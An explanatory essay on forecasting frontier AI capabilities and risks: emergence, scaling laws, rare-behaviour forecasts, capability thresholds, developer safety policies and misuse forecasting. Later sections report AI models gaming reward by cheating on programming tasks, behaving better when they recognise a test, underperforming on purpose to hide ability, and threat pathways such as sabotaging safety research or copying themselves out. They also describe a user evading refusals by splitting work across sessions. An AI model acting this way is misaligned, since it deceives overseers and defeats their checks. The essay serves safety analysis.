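*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic across a wide range of sizes, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, testing small models will not warn developers about them.

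Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come largely from how researchers score the tests. Over 92% of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer matched the correct text exactly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly. The three researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models just by choosing a stricter measure.

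A task with 20 steps shows how this happens. If the model must get every step right, and mistakes on different steps are independent, then

chance of finishing = (chance of getting one step right)²⁰

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, a developer that records only finished tasks sees almost no successes. In 100 attempts, it would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none. Scoring each step would show the model's steady progress. This is a good reason to score dangerous tasks in stages and to run enough attempts to detect a 1% success rate.

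The jump is still real. Someone breaking into a network has to complete the whole sequence, so the success rate that matters for safety is the one for the full sequence, which rises suddenly. Even a low rate can matter if an attacker can try repeatedly. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 18% when each attempt works 1% of the time, and more than 90% when each works 12% of the time.

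The developer must still forecast the success rate on each step, and a small error in that rate can produce a large error in the forecast for the whole task. Suppose it predicts that the next model will get 95% of steps right, give or take two percentage points. The model's success rate on a 20-step task could then be anywhere from 23% to 54%. New skills can also make the forecast wrong. If a model that gets 80% of steps right learns to notice and repair half its mistakes, it will end up with 90% right, and its success rate on the whole task will rise from 1% to 12% even though its first attempts are no better.

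Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that on some tasks larger models gave the correct answer a higher probability even while their scores stayed flat, but noted that this did not let anyone predict the size at which the score would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues explain well why a jump appeared, but a developer needs to know when the next one will come. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small runs can reveal about large ones, also reports that better scoring doesn't always remove the jumps.

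### Predicting scores on particular tasks

The usual way to predict a task score has two stages. Researchers first predict the large model's loss from its compute, and then use smaller models to estimate how the score depends on loss. One common form for the second stage is

*y* = *a* × exp(*c* × *x*) + *b*

where *y* is the score, *x* is the loss, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the smaller models.

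Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

Small choices by the researchers could change the result. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text, the ranking of two training datasets reversed on one reading test. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. A third test seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models were too similar.

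Academic groups could afford these models, and a frontier developer has far more runs to learn from. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may solve the problem. Their result still means that a developer has to show that a trend holds for each dangerous task it cares about, rather than infer it from a smooth loss curve.

Some of the irregularity comes from changes in the pretraining data. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work showing that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as this data stays the same, even when the size or design of the model changes. Developers can hold the data fixed within a set of test runs, but they often change it between generations of models.

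*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that replaces the fixed formula and learns from the training histories of openly available models. It predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve, and it also worked on families of models it had not seen. That is an improvement, but the error on the task that matters could still be large. The method also relies on earlier scores, which contain little information if the model has failed every time so far.

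*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that test scores also look more predictable once developers have trained models on the kind of task being tested. This would not make a dangerous ability more predictable if nobody had trained models for it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A developer may also want to know how a finished model will behave when millions of people use it. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of finding the problem. Among a million requests, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

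Real requests differ in how likely they are to produce an unwanted behaviour, and most of the danger comes from the few most likely to do so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore estimates each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour on any one attempt. A request that the model refused once may still succeed one time in 10,000, so even a test that produces no unwanted behaviour provides useful information.

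They then study how the worst request's elicitation probability rises with the number of requests, *n*. They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the most dangerous requests, this score should rise in a straight line with log *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*. Along this line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log *p* by the same fraction.

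Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most dangerous 1% of requests have at least a one-in-a-million chance of working (1 in 10⁶), and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance (1 in 10⁴). The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the requests become ten times rarer. Two more tenfold steps at the same rate give exponents of 2.67 and 1.78, so the worst request in 10,000 should work about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

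Jones and colleagues tried this on versions of Claude, using requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the probability that the worst of 90,000 would produce such instructions, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. But the average error was around fiftyfold because some forecasts had very large errors, mostly where the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer.

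Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, so they did not test what happens when real attackers look for new kinds of request after the old ones fail. Their largest forecasts also covered hundreds of thousands of requests, while a popular model gets billions. The forecasts can still help a developer decide whether a limited release is large enough to reveal a problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate the probabilities these forecasts depend on.

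### Capability indices

Some developers now track a single score for general capability across generations. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed, and included it in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places people and exam questions on one scale. In a simple version, a model with capability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* should score

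score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *s* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If *D* is 150 and *s* is 0.1, a model at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73% and one at 170 should score 88%. Because the tests share a scale, the index can carry on after models master the old ones, and it can rate a model that has taken only some of them.

An index lets a developer notice when a model departs from the trend. Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found that scores rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above the line, within the usual error. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. But that figure is an average over many skills, so Anthropic could not have learned from it how good the model would be at hacking.

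The rate of progress can change. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared several curves by how well they predicted results not yet used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A straight line fitted before those models appeared would have underestimated later progress.

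The speed of progress is hard to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so nobody can say that one gain is twice another. In the 20-step task, for example, success on each step might rise from 80% to 90% to 95%. Those gains of 10 points and then 5 make progress seem to slow down, but success on the whole task rises by 11 points and then 24, which makes the same progress seem to speed up.

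This affects decisions such as judging whether Anthropic has reached its threshold for a doubled rate of AI progress. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that the company already had. If Lewis is right, the answer depends partly on the choice of scale. An index can still show that something unusual has happened, which is a good reason to run more specific tests.

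### Compute as a warning signal

People outside a company rarely know its models' loss, so regulators have relied on compute instead. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. The reasoning comes from scaling laws, under which more compute means lower loss if the method stays the same.

Methods have changed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ two years later. A regulator that checked only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would then miss an equally capable model.

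In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. By 机器之心's account, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. The lower threshold would cover more models now, but it too will go out of date if methods keep improving.

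Compute still matters a great deal. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, produce training data and do reinforcement learning. The size of one training run excludes most of that compute. A large run is therefore a reasonable cue to look closely at a model, but a small run is poor evidence that the model is safe.

### Ability, tendency and harm

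Most of these methods predict a model's abilities, meaning what it can do when someone tries hard to get it to, rather than its tendencies, meaning how often it does those things in actual use. Jones and colleagues forecast tendencies, but only for a model that already exists. No scaling law predicts the next model's tendencies nearly as reliably as scaling laws predict its loss.

Anthropic has published early evidence from four models that went through the same later stages of training. It scored them for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what their developers intended, with lower scores being better. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Stronger pretraining may therefore make good behaviour easier to teach. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of knowing when it was being tested, so it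 may have scored low partly because it behaves better when observed. Four models are also too few to project a trend from, and a single badly designed reward in reinforcement learning could change a model's tendencies without affecting its pretraining loss.

Harm also depends on how many people get dangerous help from a model and how many of them can use it. Suppose a model can write working attack code and gives it to one in 1,000 of the people who ask. If a million people ask, 1,000 get the code, and if 2% of them can use it, there are 20 attacks. The next model might write code that 10% of people can use but give it to only one in 100,000, which would mean one attack. The more capable model would then do less harm, unless someone stole it and removed the safeguards. Loss curves don't provide any of these numbers, so to estimate them a developer has to study the people who would misuse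 its models and how well its safeguards stand up to them.

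## Capability thresholds and early-warning tests

Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Most frontier developers have therefore adopted if-then commitments, which require the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability threshold. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule. But developers still need forecasts to keep these commitments, because safeguards take months to build and a developer has to know that a threshold is near before a model crosses it.

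### From threat model to safeguard

The work starts with a threat model. In the earlier example, a small criminal group wants to break into companies' networks. It can write convincing emails and buy stolen passwords, but it can't find new flaws in software or stay hidden for weeks.

The capability threshold describes an AI model that has those missing skills, such as one that can carry out the whole attack on a reasonably well-defended company. OpenAI has a similar tier for cyber offence, which covers models that remove the bottlenecks keeping small organisations from attacking on a larger scale.

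An early-warning test uses easier tasks than the threshold does. If the threshold is an attack that would take a skilled person 40 hours, the developer might test the model on ten-hour tasks of the same kind. A model that passes is a quarter of the way to the threshold, measured by task length, and the developer should start preparing.

The required safeguards are whatever would stop the group from using the model in this way. They might include a filter that blocks requests for attack code and a team that looks for suspicious accounts. The company would also need to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filter.

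An early-warning test depends on an accurate threat model. If criminals need help with something other than what the developer assumed, such as persuading an employee to let them in, the developer will have tested for the wrong ability.

### How three developers apply it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

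Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them. The levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Another concerns misaligned models in positions of trust, and the last concerns the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry list if other developers don't.

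The three companies' thresholds for help with biological weapons look alike at first, but they measure different things.

| Developer | What the model can do | Compared with | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated | Keep or improve its existing protections |
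| OpenAI | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Have safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI | Have safeguards or halt release plans |

A fixed point of comparison, like OpenAI's, captures the total effect of a series of small improvements. If a company compared each model only with the one before, ten modest improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any of them crossing the threshold. Google DeepMind's definition includes expected harm, so besides testing the model, somebody has to estimate how many people would try to use the help and how many would succeed.

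The policies also cover different dangers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for hacking, but Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, so a model's skill at hacking would not by itself cross a threshold there. GovAI found no explanation for the removal and suggests that Anthropic may consider cyberattacks unlikely to be catastrophic. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, and its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes filters that pass cyber requests to a weaker model.

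OpenAI decides in advance which test scores count as a warning. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each version. Instead, it required its staff to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold. This makes it easier to use the best available test, but harder for outsiders to check whether the company would have reached the same conclusion under its original rules.

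### How much warning a test gives

Suppose an ability doubles every *d* months, and the developer sets its alert at 1/*k* of the threshold. The ability must double log₂(*k*) times to get from the alert to the threshold, so

lead time = *d* × log₂(*k*)

In the hacking example, the alert is at ten hours and the threshold at 40, so *k* is 4 and the model is two doublings away. METR measures ability in a similar way, by the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every seven months, which would give the developer about 14 months' warning. In November 2026 it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would cut the warning by about half, to 7.2 months.

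A developer can lose time before it notices that a model has reached the alert level. If the model reaches that level the day after a test, the developer loses nearly a whole testing interval. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

The developer then has to build the safeguard:

time to spare = lead time − testing interval − building time

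Anthropic's protections against biological weapons give a rough idea of how long such safeguards take to build. Anthropic was already working on them when it published its plans in October 2024 and began using them in May 2025, so they took at least seven months.

| Doubling time | Lead time (*k* = 4) | After a six-month testing interval | After seven months of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 8 months | 1 month to spare |
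| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 1.2 months | 5.8 months late |

Monthly tests would help, but at the faster rate the safeguard would still be about three weeks late. To keep six-month tests and finish the safeguard on time, the developer would have to set the alert at about a twelfth of the threshold, which would trigger it for many harmless models. The developer could also delay the model's release by 5.8 months, until the safeguard is ready. That protects against criminals who would use the released model, but much less against theft or damage the model causes inside the company.

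All these figures assume steady growth. If a developer planned on 14 months but the ability doubled every 3.6 months, models would be at almost four times the threshold by the end of that period. A sudden jump would also shorten the warning. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend for general capability, and a jump of that size would cut a lead time of 7.2 months to 2.2. METR's doubling times also come largely from software tasks, and skill in biology or persuasion may not grow at the same speed.

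Weak testing shortens the warning too. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. But if a test brings out only half of what a model can do, the warning comes one doubling late, which is now a delay of 3.6 months.

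The hardest number to estimate is *k*. Anthropic's original policy set it at six, measured in effective compute, which accounts for better training methods as well as more computing power. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, Anthropic's example of normal progress, a sixfold margin would last about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, it would last about five. Anthropic's tests could not establish such a margin, so in October 2024 the company replaced it with informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's results. The formula is still useful for showing how quickly warning time runs out, but a company can't calculate its own warning time without an estimate of *k*.

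### ASL-3 and the missing verdict

Anthropic organised its early safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left later levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. The ASL-3 safeguards on use are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic planned four layers of them in October 2024:

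- rules about who gets access to a less restricted model
- filters that check requests and answers as they appear
- slower, more thorough monitoring afterwards
- quick repairs when someone finds a way around the other layers

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, although it had not established that a model had crossed the threshold. Even so, this is one of the clearest successes of foresight at an AI developer. The company had named the danger, started work before it had proof, and had a safeguard ready when its evidence of low risk was no longer sufficient. Anthropic says the policy made employees treat safeguards as launch requirements, and that it met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost.

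The protection was less complete than the announcement suggested. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in August 2026. A threshold can prompt a company to build a safeguard, but someone still has to check that the safeguard runs everywhere it should.

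In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because knowing the answers is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial with novices, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, the models tested at the start of a nine-month study have less than a fifth of the ability of the newest models when it ends.

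Other thresholds have been just as hard to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the threshold then in force for AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that it relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. A few months later, it judged that Mythos 5 was below its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

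The threshold for AI research has also changed repeatedly. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI was dramatically speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down enough to keep overall progress steady. The reasoning is that steady progress is not about to accelerate out of control. Under this rule, AI could be responsible for most of the progress without crossing the threshold.

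OpenAI has had similar trouble reaching a conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Both companies have acted when they could no longer show that a model was safe, rather than when a test showed that it was dangerous. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to switch on a filter, since a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger.

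Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act. It now says that its uncertainty about how dangerous its models are makes a weak case for joint action, though its policy did encourage OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones and helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. The thresholds have therefore been more useful for getting safeguards built than for determining how dangerous a model is.

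### Risk reports and the safety roadmap

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Version 3 removed that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's reasons included ambiguous thresholds, slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards alone. The research institute RAND had judged that the strictest security level, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, was "currently not possible". GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

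Risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals, replaced the old structure. In a risk report, Anthropic has to estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would be dangerous anyway. If Anthropic finds that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days.

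A risk report suits uncertain evidence better than a single yes-or-no threshold because the company can explain what it doesn't know, but it also leaves more room for a weak argument. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. METR reviewed part of the first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), anyway. That part argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but a company can't rely on a poor argument for it when deciding what to do next.

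The roadmap is easier to assess because its goals have target dates. By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had met one goal more than two months early by building an automated red-teaming system that finds more serious weaknesses than its public bounty programme. Across eight questions and three generations of biological filters, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, rather than the weeks or months the bounties had taken, which leaves more time for repairs.

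Anthropic delayed or retired other goals. It moved the deadline for the first phase of its experimental security projects from May to September, then reported in October that it had broadly met the goal but had not focused on the physical security controls. It retired its main alignment goal while it considered which goals would be most effective. That goal had included a regular check of training data, which Anthropic stopped because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed.

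Anthropic also estimates when a danger could arise, which it rarely did under its old thresholds. It says its models could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its broadest security goal, a long list of improvements against theft and sabotage, has a deadline of 1 July 2027. If models reach that level in early 2027, some of these protections could come months too late.

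GovAI's researchers first reacted badly to version 3, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They later became more positive, since they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it was unlikely to keep. GovAI still objects that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

### Whether the list of threats is complete

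Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, contains its most explicit defence of a threat model. It lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, copying itself out of the company and undermining decisions in a major government.

The report divides the risk by type of misalignment. Some types are already known, some are unknown and widespread, and some are unknown and appear only in certain situations. For each type,

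expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic argues that the total risk is low. Its argument depends largely on the claim that current models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. If that claim is right, the lack of evidence for dangerous misalignment is some evidence that there is none.

This calculation covers only the eight pathways, so the report also relies on the claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient". The main support for this claim is that Anthropic searched for other pathways and found none that added much risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the list is useful but rejects the claim. A company that has prepared for eight dangers has learned little about how it would handle a ninth. He also points out that the threat model concentrates on intentional harm,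 while most of the damage in a recent incident at OpenAI was incidental.

The objection becomes more serious as the safeguards improve, because a company that does excellent work on every danger it has listed can be left mainly with unlisted ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the eight pathways account for 90% of the original risk, and that safeguards remove 95% of that but only half of the rest. The listed pathways then contribute 4.5% of the original risk and the unlisted ones 5%, which is more than half of what remains.

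In a later system card, Anthropic says it raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz notes that it also retroactively changed its February rating to "low". Regular reports are useful here because they give the company dated judgements to correct. Anthropic could also test its list of eight pathways by recording whether each new incident fits one of them as described before the incident.

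### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

Once every new model passes an early-warning test, the developer knows that models are above the alert level but can't tell from it whether they are at a third of the threshold or already past it. The August report covers an internal model called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios reports that Anthropic is less confident in its assessment of this model because the company's "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer register improvements.

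CoBench, one of the harder tests Anthropic has built, requires an AI model to find the causes of problems that came up in the company's own work and that its staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. Staff who followed only the index could easily have missed how much better Model 2 was at the work they were worried about.

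CoBench will also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic made the test harder by leaving out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview could solve reliably, but this approach means the company must keep finding new ones. If it changes the problems each time, it can no longer compare new scores directly with old ones, which it needs to do to estimate how fast a model is approaching 85%.

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. In an experiment that Mowshowitz describes, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any available means. The model often cheated on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. When the researchers presented the same tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often reasoned that the test was meant to check for honesty. Presenting the tasks this way made little difference to the model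 before this training. A good result on a test that the model recognises may therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave in actual use.

Anthropic recreated several cybersecurity incidents in a simulation, and its models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The models were right, so the experiment could not show what they would have done if they had believed the surroundings were real. Anthropic said it was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

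In the August report, Anthropic argues that test awareness only partly undermines its checks for misalignment. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerous. He is probably right, because a dangerous model has the most to gain from behaving well when it detects a test.

Tests of ability have the same weakness if a model deliberately does badly. In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, a model in the lowest tier may underperform slightly when told to, while one in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test. An ordinary test is a poor way to find out whether a model has reached the middle tier, because such a model could hide its ability. Developers need other evidence, such as measurements of what happens inside the model while it answers. Anthropic says it has included such measurements in all its recent system cards.

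## Foreseeing misuse

A developer can test what a model is able to do, but whether anyone misuses it also depends on what people want, what other tools they have and what is profitable. Laboratory tests provide little information about these factors. Developers have been forecasting misuse since 2018, when language models were still of little use to criminals, so their forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

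### Why ability is not enough

Suppose a scam sends personal messages to 1,000 strangers, and one message brings in $500 (the numbers are invented). If a person writes the messages at a cost of $2 each, the scam loses $1,500. If an AI model writes equally good messages for 2 cents each, the scam makes $480. A test of the model's persuasive skill would not reveal that the scam had become profitable, because the model writes no better than a person.

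If the developer then blocks the scammers, they might switch to a competitor's model at 3 cents a message and make $470. The developer has stopped the misuse of its own model, but there are just as many victims. More generally, someone gains from misusing a particular model if

*p* × *V* − *c* > the value of their best alternative

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success is worth to them, and *c* is the cost, including the risk of getting caught. Capability tests mostly measure *p*. The rest depends on the attacker and on what other companies sell.

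OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

### Two ways to generate candidates

A threat model starts with the people who might cause harm. Scammers, for example, have to find targets, start conversations, win trust over several weeks and collect the money. If they don't speak their victims' language, translation and staff time will limit how many people they can cheat. They are therefore likely to use AI to translate, to handle the first conversation with each victim, and to keep records. A former fraud investigator could probably write this threat model better than an AI researcher.

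In a red-team exercise, testers try many kinds of request on an AI model and record whatever goes wrong. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published nearly 39,000 such attempts in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to subtler, non-violent unethical content. A tester who finds that a model will act out abusive scenes has found a possible misuse that a threat model about criminals would probably have missed.

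But red-teaming doesn't show whether anyone would want the harmful answer, or how persistent they would be. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone building software to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the person split the work into smaller tasks across several sessions. A red team that tested one request at a time could have missed this weakness. Testers would do better to play the attacker from the threat model for several weeks, with the same budget and freedom to try something else after a refusal.

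### The 2018 forecast and GPT-2

The best-known early forecast is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Its 26 authors, from universities, companies and non-profits, considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. They reasoned from general properties of AI, such as how little effort it needs to repeat a task. For example, criminals usually have to choose between sending many crude messages and a few tailored ones. The report predicted that AI would weaken this trade-off, and that attackers might no longer need to speak their target's language.

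Brundage and colleagues said their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and assigned them no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the scenarios. They also expected people to invent misuses that their report had not foreseen.

A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, so it at first released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

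Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain the threat model behind this decision. OpenAI divided possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as those backed by states. It watched online forums where the first two tiers might discuss their plans. It found some talk of misuse, which had declined by May, but no significant attempts. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than it had thought, but it could not observe the most capable groups.

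The warning led OpenAI to hold back the full GPT-2 model for nine months. But the lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any. GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently, which made it a poor tool for spammers. The delay could also help only for a limited time, because other groups were building similar models and one published its own. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with outsized caution relative to its apparent power. The company now prefers to release models step by step and learn from how people use them.

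Solaiman and colleagues also warned that an easy-to-use interface could allow unskilled people to misuse language models, though they could not say when. OpenAI opened an interface to its models seven months later, in June 2020, starting with a small group of users.

### What OpenAI saw by 2022

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares the company's expectations with its first two years of running that service. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malicious software. The hundreds of people or groups it stopped were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common.

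The forecast had also led OpenAI to build the wrong safeguard. In earlier propaganda campaigns, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers. A pilot study later found that these limits had little effect on how often users broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

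The company discovered its mistake because it looked for more than the misuse it had predicted. But the cases it caught are a biased sample. A spammer who sends thousands of similar requests is much easier to notice than a propagandist who sends a few careful ones, so political misuse may have been more common than it looked.

### Predictions against the threat reports

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish threat reports describing people they have caught misusing their models. The table compares these cases from 2025 and 2026 with the predictions made in 2018 and 2019, and with the fear of biological weapons that underlies developers' current thresholds.

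| Predicted misuse | What the companies found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored deception on a large scale, even in a language the attacker doesn't speak | Scammers used AI to translate and to chat with victims | Seen |
| Automated hacking | AI agents carried out most steps of some attacks, while people chose the targets | Seen |
| Analysis of mass surveillance data | State-aligned groups used AI to profile dissidents and minorities | Seen |
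| Mass-produced propaganda that sways the public | Groups produced a lot of it, but it often reached few real people | Seen in another form |
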